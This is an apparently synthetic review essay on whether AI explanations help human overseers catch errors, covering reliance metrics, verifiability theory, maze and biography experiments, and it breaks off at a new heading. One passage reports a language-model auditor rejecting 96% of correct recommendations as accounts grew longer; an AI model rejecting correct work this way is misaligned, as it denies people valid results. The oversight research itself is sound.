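# How task difficulty for humans changes what AI explanations are worth to overseers

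## What overseers use explanations for, and how their worth is measured

An overseer is a person who must accept, reject or correct the output of an AI system, such as a doctor, lawyer or programmer reviewing a diagnosis, brief or piece of code that a model drafted. The output usually comes with an explanation of why the system gave this answer, or why the answer is right. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems intelligible to people, have long studied whether explanations help overseers catch mistakes. Their results are mixed and depend a good deal on how they measure help.

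Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied a simple form of this task in a small experiment. They asked high-school graduates to judge whether DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, had correctly answered mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam to India's institutes of technology. The participants knew the basics of all three subjects, but few could solve problems at this level. Each person saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents per correct judgment. One group saw only the problem and the answer, while the other groups also saw an explanation.

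Explanations take several forms. Feature highlights mark the parts of the input that most influenced the answer. If a classifier has labelled a hotel review fake, for example, they mark the words that pushed it toward that label. A rationale is prose that argues for the answer, as a textbook solution does. A reasoning trace is the text a model produces while working toward its answer. DeepSeek R1 shows its full trace, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seem to be summaries.

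An explanation is faithful if it truly reports what produced the answer. It helps verification if it lets the overseer establish that the answer is correct. An explanation can do either without the other. If a student guesses an integral and then differentiates the guess to confirm it, the check is an excellent reason to accept the result but doesn't show where the guess came from. If a model truthfully reports that it chose option B because B is often right in such exams, the report is faithful but doesn't help the overseer check the physics. In the exam study, the rationales came from DeepSeek V3, a different model from the one that had answered, so they could report how the answer arose only by luck. Participants still rated 83% of them helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, against 56.5% for R1's own traces. Palod and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that even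 a model's own trace may not be faithful.

### The gain over the answer alone

To find what an explanation adds, one has to subtract what the answer does by itself. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, had 27 master's students solve visual puzzles in three steps. Working alone, the students got 37.0% right. Once they saw the AI's answer they got 49.8% right, and once they saw an explanation too, 48.8%. Anyone who compared only the first step with the last would credit the explanation with a gain of 12 points that it did nothing to produce. Confidence followed another course: it stayed flat when the answer appeared and rose when the explanation did, so asking people whether they feel surer is a poor substitute for scoring their decisions. (With 27 students, a small real effect could have gone unnoticed.)

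The worth of an explanation should therefore be measured as the change it makes relative to a prediction-only condition, a comparison group that sees the AI's answer without an explanation.

A little algebra makes this exact. Let *p* be the share of the AI's answers that are right. Let *a* be the share of right answers that the overseer accepts, and *r* the share of wrong answers that the overseer rejects. An overseer decides correctly by accepting a right answer or by rejecting a wrong one, so

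accuracy = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*r*.

Write Δ*a* and Δ*r* for the changes in *a* and *r* when the explanation joins the answer. The AI is the same in both conditions, so *p* stays put, and

worth = *p*Δ*a* + (1 − *p*)Δ*r*.

Suppose an explanation makes overseers 10 percentage points more likely to accept right answers and 20 points less likely to reject wrong ones. If the AI is right nine times in ten, the explanation raises the overseers' accuracy by 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 points. If the AI is right half the time, it lowers their accuracy by 5 points, even though they respond to the explanation in the same way. The explanation lowers overseers' accuracy whenever the AI's own accuracy, *p*, is below two thirds. A finding that explanations help therefore depends partly on the AI in the experiment, and may not hold for a better or worse one.

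Published figures fit the same formula. Cohen and colleagues also gave students questions from the American law-school admission test, with AI answers that were right 60% of the time. Because these are multiple-choice questions, *r* here is the share of wrong AI answers that students replaced with the right one, which is harder than just rejecting them. The prediction-only group accepted 62.5% of right answers and corrected 27.5% of wrong ones, for an accuracy of 48.5%. The group given a rationale from ChatGPT-5 accepted 89.2% and corrected 47.5%, for an accuracy of 72.5%. Of the 24 points gained, 16 came from accepting more right answers and 8 from correcting more wrong ones. Each group had only 20 students, but an explanation that raises both rates is an improvement however they are weighted.

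Most cases are less clear-cut, and an explanation's worth then depends on how errors are weighted. The formula treats accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one as equally bad, which they rarely are. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) gives the example of a physician deciding on a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease scores 1, a biopsy that finds none scores 0, and skipping the biopsy scores a fixed value in between. If that value is 0.1, missing a disease is nine times as bad as doing a needless biopsy. If accepting a wrong answer is *k* times as bad as rejecting a right one, the worth becomes *p*Δ*a* + *k*(1 − *p*)Δ*r*. The invented explanation that gained 7 points with the good AI then does harm when *k* exceeds 4.5.

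In the exam study, rationales raised acceptance of right answers from 60.4% to 74.0%, but also raised acceptance of wrong ones from 54.2% to 58.0%. Accuracy rose by between four and five points. On these figures, rationales do more harm than good if a wrong acceptance is more than about three and a half times as harmful as a wrong rejection, which is a modest ratio for medicine or a safety-critical system.

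### Why accuracy alone cannot show discrimination

Discrimination is how well an overseer tells right AI answers from wrong ones. Accuracy can rise without any improvement in discrimination if the overseer accepts more answers. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, consider an overseer with no discrimination, who accepts the same share *A* of right and wrong answers. On yes-or-no tasks, that overseer's expected accuracy is (1 − *p*) + (2*p* − 1)*A*, where *p* is the AI's accuracy. If the AI is better than a coin toss, expected accuracy rises linearly with *A*. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, an explanation that raises acceptance from 50% to 70% lifts accuracy from 50% to 58%, even though the overseer is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy peaks at the AI's own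 70% when the overseer accepts every answer and so contributes nothing. Schoeffer and colleagues note that people may have no discrimination when a task is too difficult for them.

Real overseers can usually tell right answers from wrong ones to some degree. Signal detection theory, a tool from the psychology of perception, separates this ability from their willingness to say yes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring AI systems as a signal detection task throughout. The theory describes each overseer with two numbers. Sensitivity, *d′*, measures how far apart right and wrong answers look to the overseer. It equals *z*(*a*) − *z*(1 − *r*), where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The criterion, *c*, is the amount of evidence the overseer requires before saying yes. The invented overseer in the table below has a *d′* of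 1 in every row, and only the criterion changes.

| Evidence demanded | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy at *p* = 0.9 | Accuracy at *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much | 50% | 16% | 53% | 67% |
| Some | 69% | 31% | 69% | 69% |
| Little | 84% | 50% | 81% | 67% |

With the good AI, accuracy rises by 28 points, but the overseer's ability to detect errors does not change and acceptance of wrong answers triples. If an experiment reports only accuracy, readers cannot distinguish this result from real improvement.

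Such criterion shifts occur. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people to judge whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words, some with help from stored GPT-4 outputs that were right 70% of the time. Accuracy and *d′* did not differ reliably between the designs. But people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say the theme was present than people without AI, and the estimated shift was larger when the recommendation came with an explanation and cues about uncertainty. People who knew more about the task discriminated better, but their knowledge did not affect the criterion.

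Explanations can also make overseers reject more, at least when the overseer is a machine. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had five language models audit restaurant recommendations, some with planted errors. It varied how elaborate an account of the checking came with each recommendation. The models caught nearly every error at every level of detail. But as the accounts grew longer, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%, while the two frontier models barely changed.

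### Reliance, appropriate and otherwise

Overreliance is accepting a wrong AI answer, and under-reliance is rejecting a right one. Appropriate reliance would then mean accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, but researchers disagree about how to measure it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found three competing definitions. The definitions differ, for example, on cases where a person starts with a wrong answer, gets wrong advice from the AI, and ends up wrong. The traditional definition, used in ten of the studies, counts this as overreliance. Ten others exclude such cases because the AI did not cause the person to abandon a right answer. Plain accuracy was the most common measure, used in 16 of the 22 experiments, and Raees and Papangelis add that studies often do not account for task difficulty.

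The narrower definition comes from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. They ask people to answer first, then show them the advice and let them revise. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person who began wrong switches to correct advice. Relative self-reliance is the share in which a person who began right keeps their answer despite wrong advice. They tested the measures on about 200 people spotting fake hotel reviews with help from a simple text classifier, far weaker than current models. Feature highlights raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, a result on the edge of statistical significance, and left relative self-reliance at about 70%, so they helped people take good advice but not resist bad advice. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that people who have already committed to an answer may cling to it, and that in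 many real settings nobody answers before seeing the advice.

Complementary performance means that a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. Schemmer and colleagues use it as their test of appropriate reliance, and their participants did not reach it. It gets harder to reach as the AI improves. Schoeffer and colleagues show that on yes-or-no tasks, an overseer who accepts fewer than 80% of a 90%-accurate AI's answers cannot beat the AI, however well they choose which answers to reject. The students who saw ChatGPT-5's rationales scored 72.5%, beating the AI's 60%. That study had no group answering the law-school questions unaided, but the group that saw only the AI's predictions scored 48.5%, so students alone would probably not have reached 72.5%.

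When a person and an AI perform worse together than they could, the person may have accepted too many of the AI's answers or the wrong ones. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate the two by imagining a rational decision-maker who follows the AI exactly as often as the real participants do, but on the best-chosen cases. The gap in performance between a fully rational decision-maker and this one is the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little. The gap between this one and the real participants is the loss from poor discrimination, or misjudging which answers to accept. They applied this method to a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who had suspected overreliance when explanations failed to help on law-school questions. People did follow the AI too often, but nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong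 questions, and explanations did not reliably reduce that loss.

### What an explanation could be worth at most

Decision theory also limits how much an explanation can be worth. Guo, Ustun and Hullman call the measured gain from adding an explanation its "behavioral value", which is the worth defined above with payoffs in place of accuracy. They prove that if an explanation is computed from the input and the AI's answer, a perfectly rational overseer who already has both gains nothing from it, because it adds no information. Such explanations can help only because people fail to extract everything from the information they already have. The largest possible gain is the gap between what people achieve and what the input would allow.

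That gap varies greatly by task. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a 2019 experiment on fake hotel reviews, which people judge poorly on their own, and found that highlights raised accuracy by 10 points. When people sorted product reviews into positive and negative, explanations added almost nothing, and there was little room for improvement. In the hotel reviews, highlighting random words also raised accuracy by 7 points, so a gain may not mean that people checked carefully.

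A companion paper, *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), estimates how much better a rational decision-maker could do with people's existing decisions plus a given piece of information than with those decisions alone. The researchers then built feature highlights to show where this unused information lies. Participants who saw these along with standard highlights reduced their errors more than participants who saw only standard highlights.

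### The claim in dispute

Stated in terms of the formula, a common claim about explanations becomes a hypothesis with three parts. On tasks that people do easily, explanations are worth little, because overseers already accept nearly all right answers and reject nearly all wrong ones, so neither rate can rise much. On harder tasks, their worth is positive in some cases, depending on the task and the explanation. On tasks beyond any human ability, nobody can check the explanation, so it cannot improve discrimination. This last part is the hardest to test, because an experimenter must know which answers are right to compute *a* and *r*. Studies therefore use stand-ins, such as school leavers given exam problems whose solutions the experimenter has.

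Researchers disagree about how task difficulty changes the worth of explanations. Under Fok and Weld's verifiability theory, which Guo, Ustun and Hullman dispute, explanations become worth more as tasks get harder if checking them takes little effort compared with solving the task. Others think people can check answers only to questions they could almost have answered themselves. Sceptics think explanations mostly persuade people to accept answers, whether right or wrong. Supporters of debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides, expect people to be able to judge questions they cannot solve. Some conclude that overseers need a different kind of evidence for the hardest tasks.

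## The view that explanations gain worth on harder tasks when they are cheap to check

Most earlier experiments found that explanations did not stop people from accepting wrong AI answers, and some found that they made the problem worse. Many researchers blamed habits of thought, such as anchoring on the first answer one sees. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) argued instead that people choose whether to check. It suggested that checking the explanation in those experiments took about as much work as doing the task, so people had little reason to check. If this is right, explanations should become useful when a task is hard but its explanation is easy to check.

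### Solving, checking or accepting

Overseers given an AI's answer can solve the task themselves, use the explanation to verify the answer, or accept it without checking. Accepting takes no effort, but the overseer is then wrong whenever the AI is. Vasconcelos and colleagues borrow from behavioural economics the idea that people weigh the effort of each option against what a right answer is worth to them, often without noticing, and take the option that comes out best. For example, people rarely send an automatically suggested reply to an important email from their boss, because a mistake would do them too much harm.

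Vasconcelos and colleagues describe this in words, and a small calculation can illustrate it. Suppose a right answer is worth 50 cents to an overseer and the AI is right 80% of the time, so accepting its answer is worth 40 cents on average. Suppose also that solving a hard maze always succeeds but takes effort the overseer would pay 30 cents to avoid, so solving is worth 20 cents, and that checking the explanation catches every error and takes 2 cents' worth of effort. An overseer who checks can accept the 80% of answers that pass and solve the other mazes unaided, which is worth 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 20 − 2 = 42 cents on average. The other rows of the table change one or two of these numbers.

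| Situation | Accept | Solve | Check, and solve if the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard maze, checking costs 2 cents | 40 | 20 | 42 |
| Hard maze, checking costs 30 cents | 40 | 20 | 14 |
| Easy maze (solving costs 3 cents), checking costs 2 cents | 40 | 47 | 47.4 |
| Hard maze, checking costs 2 cents, AI right 99% of the time | 49.5 | 20 | 47.7 |

Without an explanation, this overseer would accept the AI's answer to a hard maze, errors included. An explanation that takes little effort to check makes checking the best option, but one that takes as much effort to check as solving the maze changes nothing. On an easy maze, the overseer would have found the right exit anyway, so the explanation prevents no errors and saves effort worth less than a cent.

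The last row follows from the same reasoning, although Vasconcelos and colleagues did not test it. Checking is worthwhile only if it costs less than the chance of an error multiplied by what the overseer can still earn after finding one. Here the limit is 4 cents when the AI is right 80% of the time and 0.2 cents when it is right 99% of the time. As AI systems improve, explanations must become much cheaper to check, or people will stop checking them.

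### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes because they could control the difficulty. Each maze had a start and four exits, and participants had to identify the true exit. Easy mazes were 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25, and hard ones 50 by 50. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had reached alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path ran through a wall. The five studies had 731 participants in total, all online workers. They practised with feedback and then worked without it.

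The table gives the main results for overreliance. A positive number means that people accepted more wrong answers in the condition named first.

| Comparison | Maze | Difference | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone vs highlighted path | Easy | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Answer alone vs highlighted path | Medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Answer alone vs highlighted path | Hard | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
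| Written directions vs highlighted path | Medium | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Written directions vs highlighted path | Hard | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| 1-cent bonus vs 50-cent bonus | Hard | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

These are estimates from a statistical model, and Vasconcelos and colleagues do not state their unit. They can't be percentage points, because one interval elsewhere in the results reaches 154. Log-odds would fit, and if that is the unit, highlighted paths cut the odds of accepting a wrong answer on a hard maze by more than 80%.

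In the first study, with 340 people, highlighted paths made no observable difference to overreliance on easy or medium mazes but reduced it on hard ones. They also raised accuracy on hard mazes, though the researchers had not planned that analysis. This pattern fits the cost-benefit account, but the evidence that difficulty made the difference is weaker than it looks, because the interval for easy mazes is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one on hard mazes, and the paper has no direct test of whether the two effects differ. Vasconcelos and colleagues had also predicted a reduction on medium mazes, and afterwards suggested that those mazes were not hard enough.

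The comparison with written directions is more convincing. In the second study, another 170 people received the AI's path as a list of moves (such as "left, up, right") beside the maze. The list contained the same information as the highlights, but people had to trace it square by square, which was as complex as solving the maze, according to *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). At every level of difficulty, people who saw the list accepted about as many wrong answers as people who saw no explanation. So the effort of checking mattered even when the content stayed the same. The result also counts against the idea that any explanation makes people trust the AI more, since the directions did not increase overreliance either.

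A small exploratory study then made the errors as obvious as possible. For 16 people the highlighting stopped where the path hit a wall, and for 15 others it turned blue beyond the wall. Nobody in the blue group accepted a wrong answer, but each person saw about three, so this result rests on some 45 decisions. Few real overseers could get this kind of help, because a system that can colour its own mistakes has already detected them, and a person isn't needed to find them.

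The remaining studies tested the economic side of the account. In one, 114 people worked on hard mazes for a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents per correct answer, and they accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers at the higher rate. Highlighted paths again reduced overreliance, by an estimated 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36). In the last study, 76 people chose between doing a maze with only the AI's answer for 100 credits and doing it with an added explanation for fewer credits. The researchers adjusted the lower offer after each choice to find the amount at which each person valued the two options equally. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path on medium mazes than on easy ones (5 to 29), and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions (10 to 28). People who planned to accept the AI's answer without checking it would have had no reason to give up credits for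 an explanation.

### Explanations as certificates

Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) draws on these and other experiments to argue more generally that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps a person verify the answer. It also argues that, for a single decision, it matters little whether the explanation is faithful.

On this theory, feature highlights usually fail because they describe how the AI reached its answer. Suppose a classifier labels a film review positive and highlights the phrases that influenced the label, such as praise for the special effects. The highlights look sensible, but the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible, so the overseer still has to read the whole review. The AI can also be right for a bad reason. An overseer who notices the bad reason may reject a correct answer, or else has to solve the task from scratch,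 which saves no time.

When an explanation does allow verification, even a poor AI can help. Suppose an overseer can always tell whether the AI is right, accepts its right answers, and solves the other tasks alone. If the AI is right with probability *p* and the overseer alone with probability *h*, then

accuracy = *p* + (1 − *p*)*h*.

Fok and Weld give the example of a person who classifies half of a set of images correctly, with help from an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Together they reach 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%. With the figures from the maze experiments, 80% for the AI and 83.5% for people, perfect checking would give almost 97%. The result is higher than either partner's own accuracy as long as both sometimes err, so perfect verification guarantees complementary performance. (The formula assumes that people do as well on the tasks the AI gets wrong as on the rest.)

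Fok and Weld compare explanations of this kind to certificates, a concept from the theory of computation. Their example is three-colouring, the problem of deciding whether a set of points, some of them joined by lines, can be coloured red, green or blue so that no line joins two points of the same colour. With 20 points there are 3²⁰ possible colourings, about 3.5 billion, and every extra point triples the number. Some methods are faster than trying them all, but computer scientists expect any method's running time to grow exponentially in the worst case.

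Anyone given a colouring that works can check it by confirming that the two ends of each line have different colours. Twice as many lines take only twice as long to check. The colouring is a certificate, which is evidence that makes a "yes" answer quick to check, however long it took to find. The yes-or-no problems that have such certificates form a class called NP. Three-colouring is NP-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems in NP. A fast way to solve it would give a fast way to solve every other problem in the class.

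A highlighted path works in the same way. Solving a maze can mean exploring many dead ends, while checking a path means following one line and looking for walls. The gap in effort tends to widen as mazes grow, so an explanation should gain worth as the task gets harder. The comparison is loose in that mazes are not NP-complete, and a computer can solve a 50-by-50 maze by visiting each of its 2,500 squares at most once, but oversight depends on the gap in human effort.

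Most explanations let an overseer verify an AI's answer partly but not fully. They allow little verification when the task is predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, because the outcome depends partly on events that have not happened yet. They allow nearly full verification when the task is solving a maze. Fok and Weld conjecture that a path showing only 90% of the route would still save enough effort to help. If the question were which of three exits is nearest, they expect that a path to one exit would be of little use, since the overseer would have to find the other routes, but that the shortest paths to all three would help. They tested none of these conjectures. Even in the last case, a drawn path proves that a route of that length exists, but not that it is the shortest. The overseer would have to trust the AI on that unless the maze has no loops, so that only one route leads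 to each exit.

### Why a bad path proves so little

The same difficulty arises whenever the right answer is "no". One route is enough to show that an exit can be reached, but showing that it can't be reached requires ruling out every route, and a path that runs into a wall shows only that this path fails. Fok and Weld call this one-sided verifiability. A sound explanation can show an overseer that an answer is right, but a faulty one leaves open whether the answer is right or wrong.

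In the maze experiments, the simulated AI's path was always valid when its answer was right and always crossed a wall when its answer was wrong. Participants could therefore treat a bad path as proof of a wrong exit, and they could learn this in the practice rounds. Real systems sometimes reach right answers by faulty reasoning, so the experiments probably overstate how much an overseer can learn from a flawed explanation.

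Some negative answers do have certificates. An unbroken line of wall between the start and an exit proves that no route exists, and four points all joined to one another prove that no three-colouring exists. But many graphs that cannot be three-coloured contain no such group, and nobody has found a type of short certificate that works for all of them.

Showing that a particular answer is wrong is often easier than showing that no answer exists. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) bases a procedure on this. A critic model that objects to an answer must supply a witness, such as a counterexample or a failing test, which a verifier can check within a fixed budget of effort. The critic may also object that the answer skips too many steps for anyone to verify it within the budget, which makes whoever gave the answer responsible for making it checkable.

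### The 29 earlier settings

To support their theory, Fok and Weld listed 29 experimental settings in which people made decisions with AI advice and explanations. They judged that the explanations allowed verification in five settings, and people achieved complementary performance in all five. People achieved it in only three of the other 24, and those three were ambiguous because people also achieved it when they saw only the AI's answers and confidence.

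The chance of picking exactly these five successes at random from the 29 settings is about one in 119,000, so the pattern is almost certainly not a coincidence. The reason may be that verification produces complementary performance, or that Fok and Weld were more inclined to see verification where they knew that people had done well. They describe no procedure for making this judgment, such as using independent raters who did not know the results.

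At least one pair of Fok and Weld's judgments is hard to explain otherwise. In an experiment by Parrish and colleagues, people answered multiple-choice questions about long documents with help from written arguments. Fok and Weld judged that these arguments did not allow verification, and the participants did not achieve complementary performance. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) also used multiple-choice questions, some of them about long texts that participants had limited time to read. Fok and Weld judged that verification was possible in this study, and the participants did achieve complementary performance. One difference is that Bowman and colleagues let people question an AI assistant freely. This may well make checking easier, but the benefit may then come from the conversation and not from any explanation shown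 with an answer. The same caveat applies to *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), another of the five.

Two more of the successes involved factual questions. Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *What can AI do for me?*, had experts and novices play a trivia game with a computer teammate that explained its guesses in three ways. González, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, showed or read out supporting text to more than 500 people. The text helped them judge answers but could also lead them to accept wrong ones, so verification was still far from complete. The fifth success is the maze study. All five used AI systems that were simulated or much weaker than current ones.

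Guo and colleagues reject the theory itself. They argue that a verifiable explanation is the same as a useful one only if explanations help by revealing the truth directly, and they can also help by drawing attention to what people had overlooked. Fok and Weld had judged the highlights in the fake hotel reviews unverifiable, yet those highlights raised accuracy.

The two sides partly measure different things. Fok and Weld ask about complementary performance, which the hotel-review participants did not reach. Fok and Weld could reply that the highlights merely led people to follow an AI that was better at the task than they were. The gain from random highlights supports that reply, because random highlights carried no information. Still, the real highlights helped those participants, whatever the reason. It is therefore safer to claim that only verifiable explanations help people tell correct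 AI advice from incorrect advice than to claim that only verifiable explanations improve accuracy.

A fairer test would measure verifiability instead of leaving it to judgment. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose such a measure. They divide AI answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether a rater judged it correctly without an explanation. The score is the rater's accuracy with the explanation, averaged over the four groups. A rater who accepts every answer scores 0.5, and a perfect rater scores 1. But this score can't test Fok and Weld's theory, because it defines a verifiable explanation as one that people judge well with, which makes the theory true by definition. A test needs a measure of how much effort checking takes that doesn't depend on how well people judge, such as the time it takes to trace a path.

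Zhu and colleagues' results fit the cost-benefit account. They asked 19 undergraduates to judge answers to competition mathematics problems, half of them wrong. The students were right 83.6% of the time without an explanation and 80.9% with one, so they had little need of it. Language models that had to judge without reasoning first improved from 55.0% to 84.8% with an explanation. When the same models could reason first, they improved only from 85.0% to 90.8%. Explanations helped most when the rater could not do the work unaided. The largest gain is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose half of the problems from those that models had misjudged without an explanation.

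### From mazes to real oversight

Vasconcelos and colleagues first tried to test their account on a more realistic task. In two studies, they asked people questions about Wikipedia text and highlighted the passage that contained the AI's answer. The easy version had one paragraph and the hard version had five. They saw no large effect and stopped both studies early. Many participants had skimmed the five paragraphs for key words, so the researchers concluded that the hard version was not hard enough. This explanation is plausible, but they found support for their account only after moving to a task designed to suit it.

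Later experiments with language models suggest that the effort of checking matters outside mazes too. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Links to sources, which give people something to check, increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contained visible inconsistencies.

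However, harder questions did not always make such aids more useful. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three groups of people checking AI answers against a document. One group had only the document, and the others also saw either retrieved passages or a language model's explanation. Overall, both aids made checking more efficient without reducing accuracy. But on complex answers, such as lists and summaries, accuracy was slightly lower with either aid than with the document alone, perhaps because people accepted the answer when checking became laborious. No single passage can confirm a list drawn from many parts of a document, so checking gets harder along with the task.

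Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested people on questions about specialist knowledge, long texts and deception. Participants saw the two most likely answers from GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, each with a short explanation. On the questions where the model was least confident, this raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. Suggestions helped most when they made checking easier, for instance by narrowing a long text down to one hypothesis. On tedious tasks, people used wrong suggestions as a shortcut. These results fit the cost-benefit account, but no participants saw the answers without explanations, so we can't tell how much the explanations themselves contributed.

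If ease of checking is what counts, developers could require AI systems to supply something checkable with every answer. But in *The Price of an Explanation* (2026), a system that gave only answers solved 93 of 120 grid puzzles, while systems that also had to produce a verifiable explanation solved 68. The answer-only system had a slightly larger computing budget, and the others solved seven puzzles that it never solved. Even so, an organisation that accepted only checkable answers would miss some correct ones.

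Mazes also represent only one kind of difficulty. Their solutions take long to find but are obvious once found, whereas other tasks are hard because several answers look plausible however long one looks. Mazes require almost no knowledge, and Vasconcelos and colleagues chose them partly because everyone can see when a line crosses a wall. Fok and Weld accept that verification depends on knowing what a solution looks like. They cite research on human groups from the 1980s, in which a single member with the right answer to a mathematical problem could persuade the whole group, but only if the others knew enough to recognise a correct solution.

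## The view that people can check only what they could nearly answer themselves

Some researchers think that recognising a correct solution takes nearly as much knowledge of the subject as finding it, and that explanations therefore help only with decisions overseers could almost have made alone. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) argue for this view in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* and test it in an experiment on feature highlights.

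They argue that an explanation can expose an error only if the overseer has something to compare it with. For example, an AI might read a woman's short biography, label her a professor, and highlight the words "master's degree". A reader who has noticed that she built her career at an elementary school knows that she is a teacher, sees that a master's degree is a poor reason to think otherwise, and rejects the answer. But another biography might describe the founder of a centre for children with learning difficulties, who could be a teacher or a psychologist. Highlights on "learning difficulties" would look like a sensible reason for either label, and the reader would have no firm answer to compare with the AI's.

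This is compatible with the verifiability theory of Fok and Weld, who also think that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. In a maze, everyone can check the AI's path against the same walls. Zhang and colleagues wanted to know what happens when a task has no such shared reference, so they studied what they call decision difficulty, which comes from having several plausible answers to choose from.

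### The biography experiment

In June 2023, 200 people in the US, the UK and Canada, nearly all with a university degree, sorted short biographies into five professions: teacher, professor, physician, surgeon and psychologist. The AI, a simple word-counting classifier far weaker than a current language model, had been right 89% of the time in tests. Of the participants, 103 saw only the AI's answer, and the other 97 also saw highlights on the words that counted most for and against it.

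People can over-rely on the AI only where it is wrong, so the analysis covers 14 biographies that the classifier had mislabelled. The researchers chose them using answers from 12 volunteers, dropping any biography on which the most common answer matched the AI's mistake. Each participant sorted nine of the 14 without AI and the other five with it, mixed in with 14 biographies on which the AI was right. The split was random, so some participants sorted each biography with AI and others sorted it without. Participants received no feedback and were not told how accurate the AI was.

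The answers people gave without AI supplied the measure of difficulty. Let *a* here be the share of people who chose the most common answer. The difficulty score is

*d* = 1 − (*a* − 0.2)/0.8.

With five professions to choose from, *a* cannot fall below 0.2. The score therefore runs from 0, when everyone agrees, to 1, when people's choices split evenly across all five. If 90% choose the same profession, *d* = 1 − 0.7/0.8 = 0.125. If 60% do, *d* = 1 − 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The easiest biography, with a score of 0.055, described the woman who had built her career at an elementary school. The hardest in the published list, at 0.611, described the founder of the children's centre.

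The table groups the biographies by score. Its percentages are estimates for a typical participant, calculated from the coefficients that Zhang and colleagues published.

| Biographies | Outcome | No AI | AI's answer | AI's answer with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (3, below 0.25) | Chose the AI's wrong answer | 4% | 21% | 13% |
| | Chose the right answer | 93% | 78% | 86% |
| Medium (8, from 0.25 to 0.5) | Chose the AI's wrong answer | 26% | 48% | 43% |
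| | Chose the right answer | 57% | 43% | 49% |
| Hard (3, above 0.5) | Chose the AI's wrong answer | 51% | 74% | 77% |
| | Chose the right answer | 34% | 18% | 20% |

On easy biographies, highlights lowered agreement with the AI's wrong answers by about 8 points. On hard ones, highlights did not help, and agreement was slightly higher with them. Zhang and colleagues fitted a model to all 14 scores and found a similar pattern. At a difficulty of 0.125, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were about 2.3 times as high without highlights as with them. At 0.5 there was no difference, and at 0.611 the odds were about 1.3 times as high with highlights as without.

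The statistical support for this is modest. The effect of highlights changed significantly with difficulty for agreement with wrong answers (*p* = 0.039) but not for accuracy (*p* = 0.118). Within each difficulty group, highlights made no significant difference to agreement (*p* = 0.141 for easy biographies, 0.21 for medium and 0.585 for hard) or to accuracy. These results are some evidence that highlights become less useful as decisions get harder, but much weaker evidence that they help on easy decisions or do harm on hard ones. The easy and hard groups contain only three biographies each, and the model accounts for differences between participants but not between individual biographies within a group, so the evidence is probably weaker than the *p*-value of 0.039 suggests.

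The analysis leaves out the biographies on which the AI was right, so it can't show whether people who saw highlights became better at spotting errors or a little more reluctant to follow the AI in general.

The hard biographies raise a problem for the argument. About half of the people who sorted them without AI chose the same wrong answer as the AI, and only a third chose the right one. Many participants therefore had their own answer to compare with the AI's, but it was the same wrong answer. Whether some of these answers are wrong is also debatable. One biography describes a woman who was a professor of public policy at Harvard for ten years, yet "professor" counts as an error because the dataset lists her as a psychologist.

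### Difficulty measured in the brain

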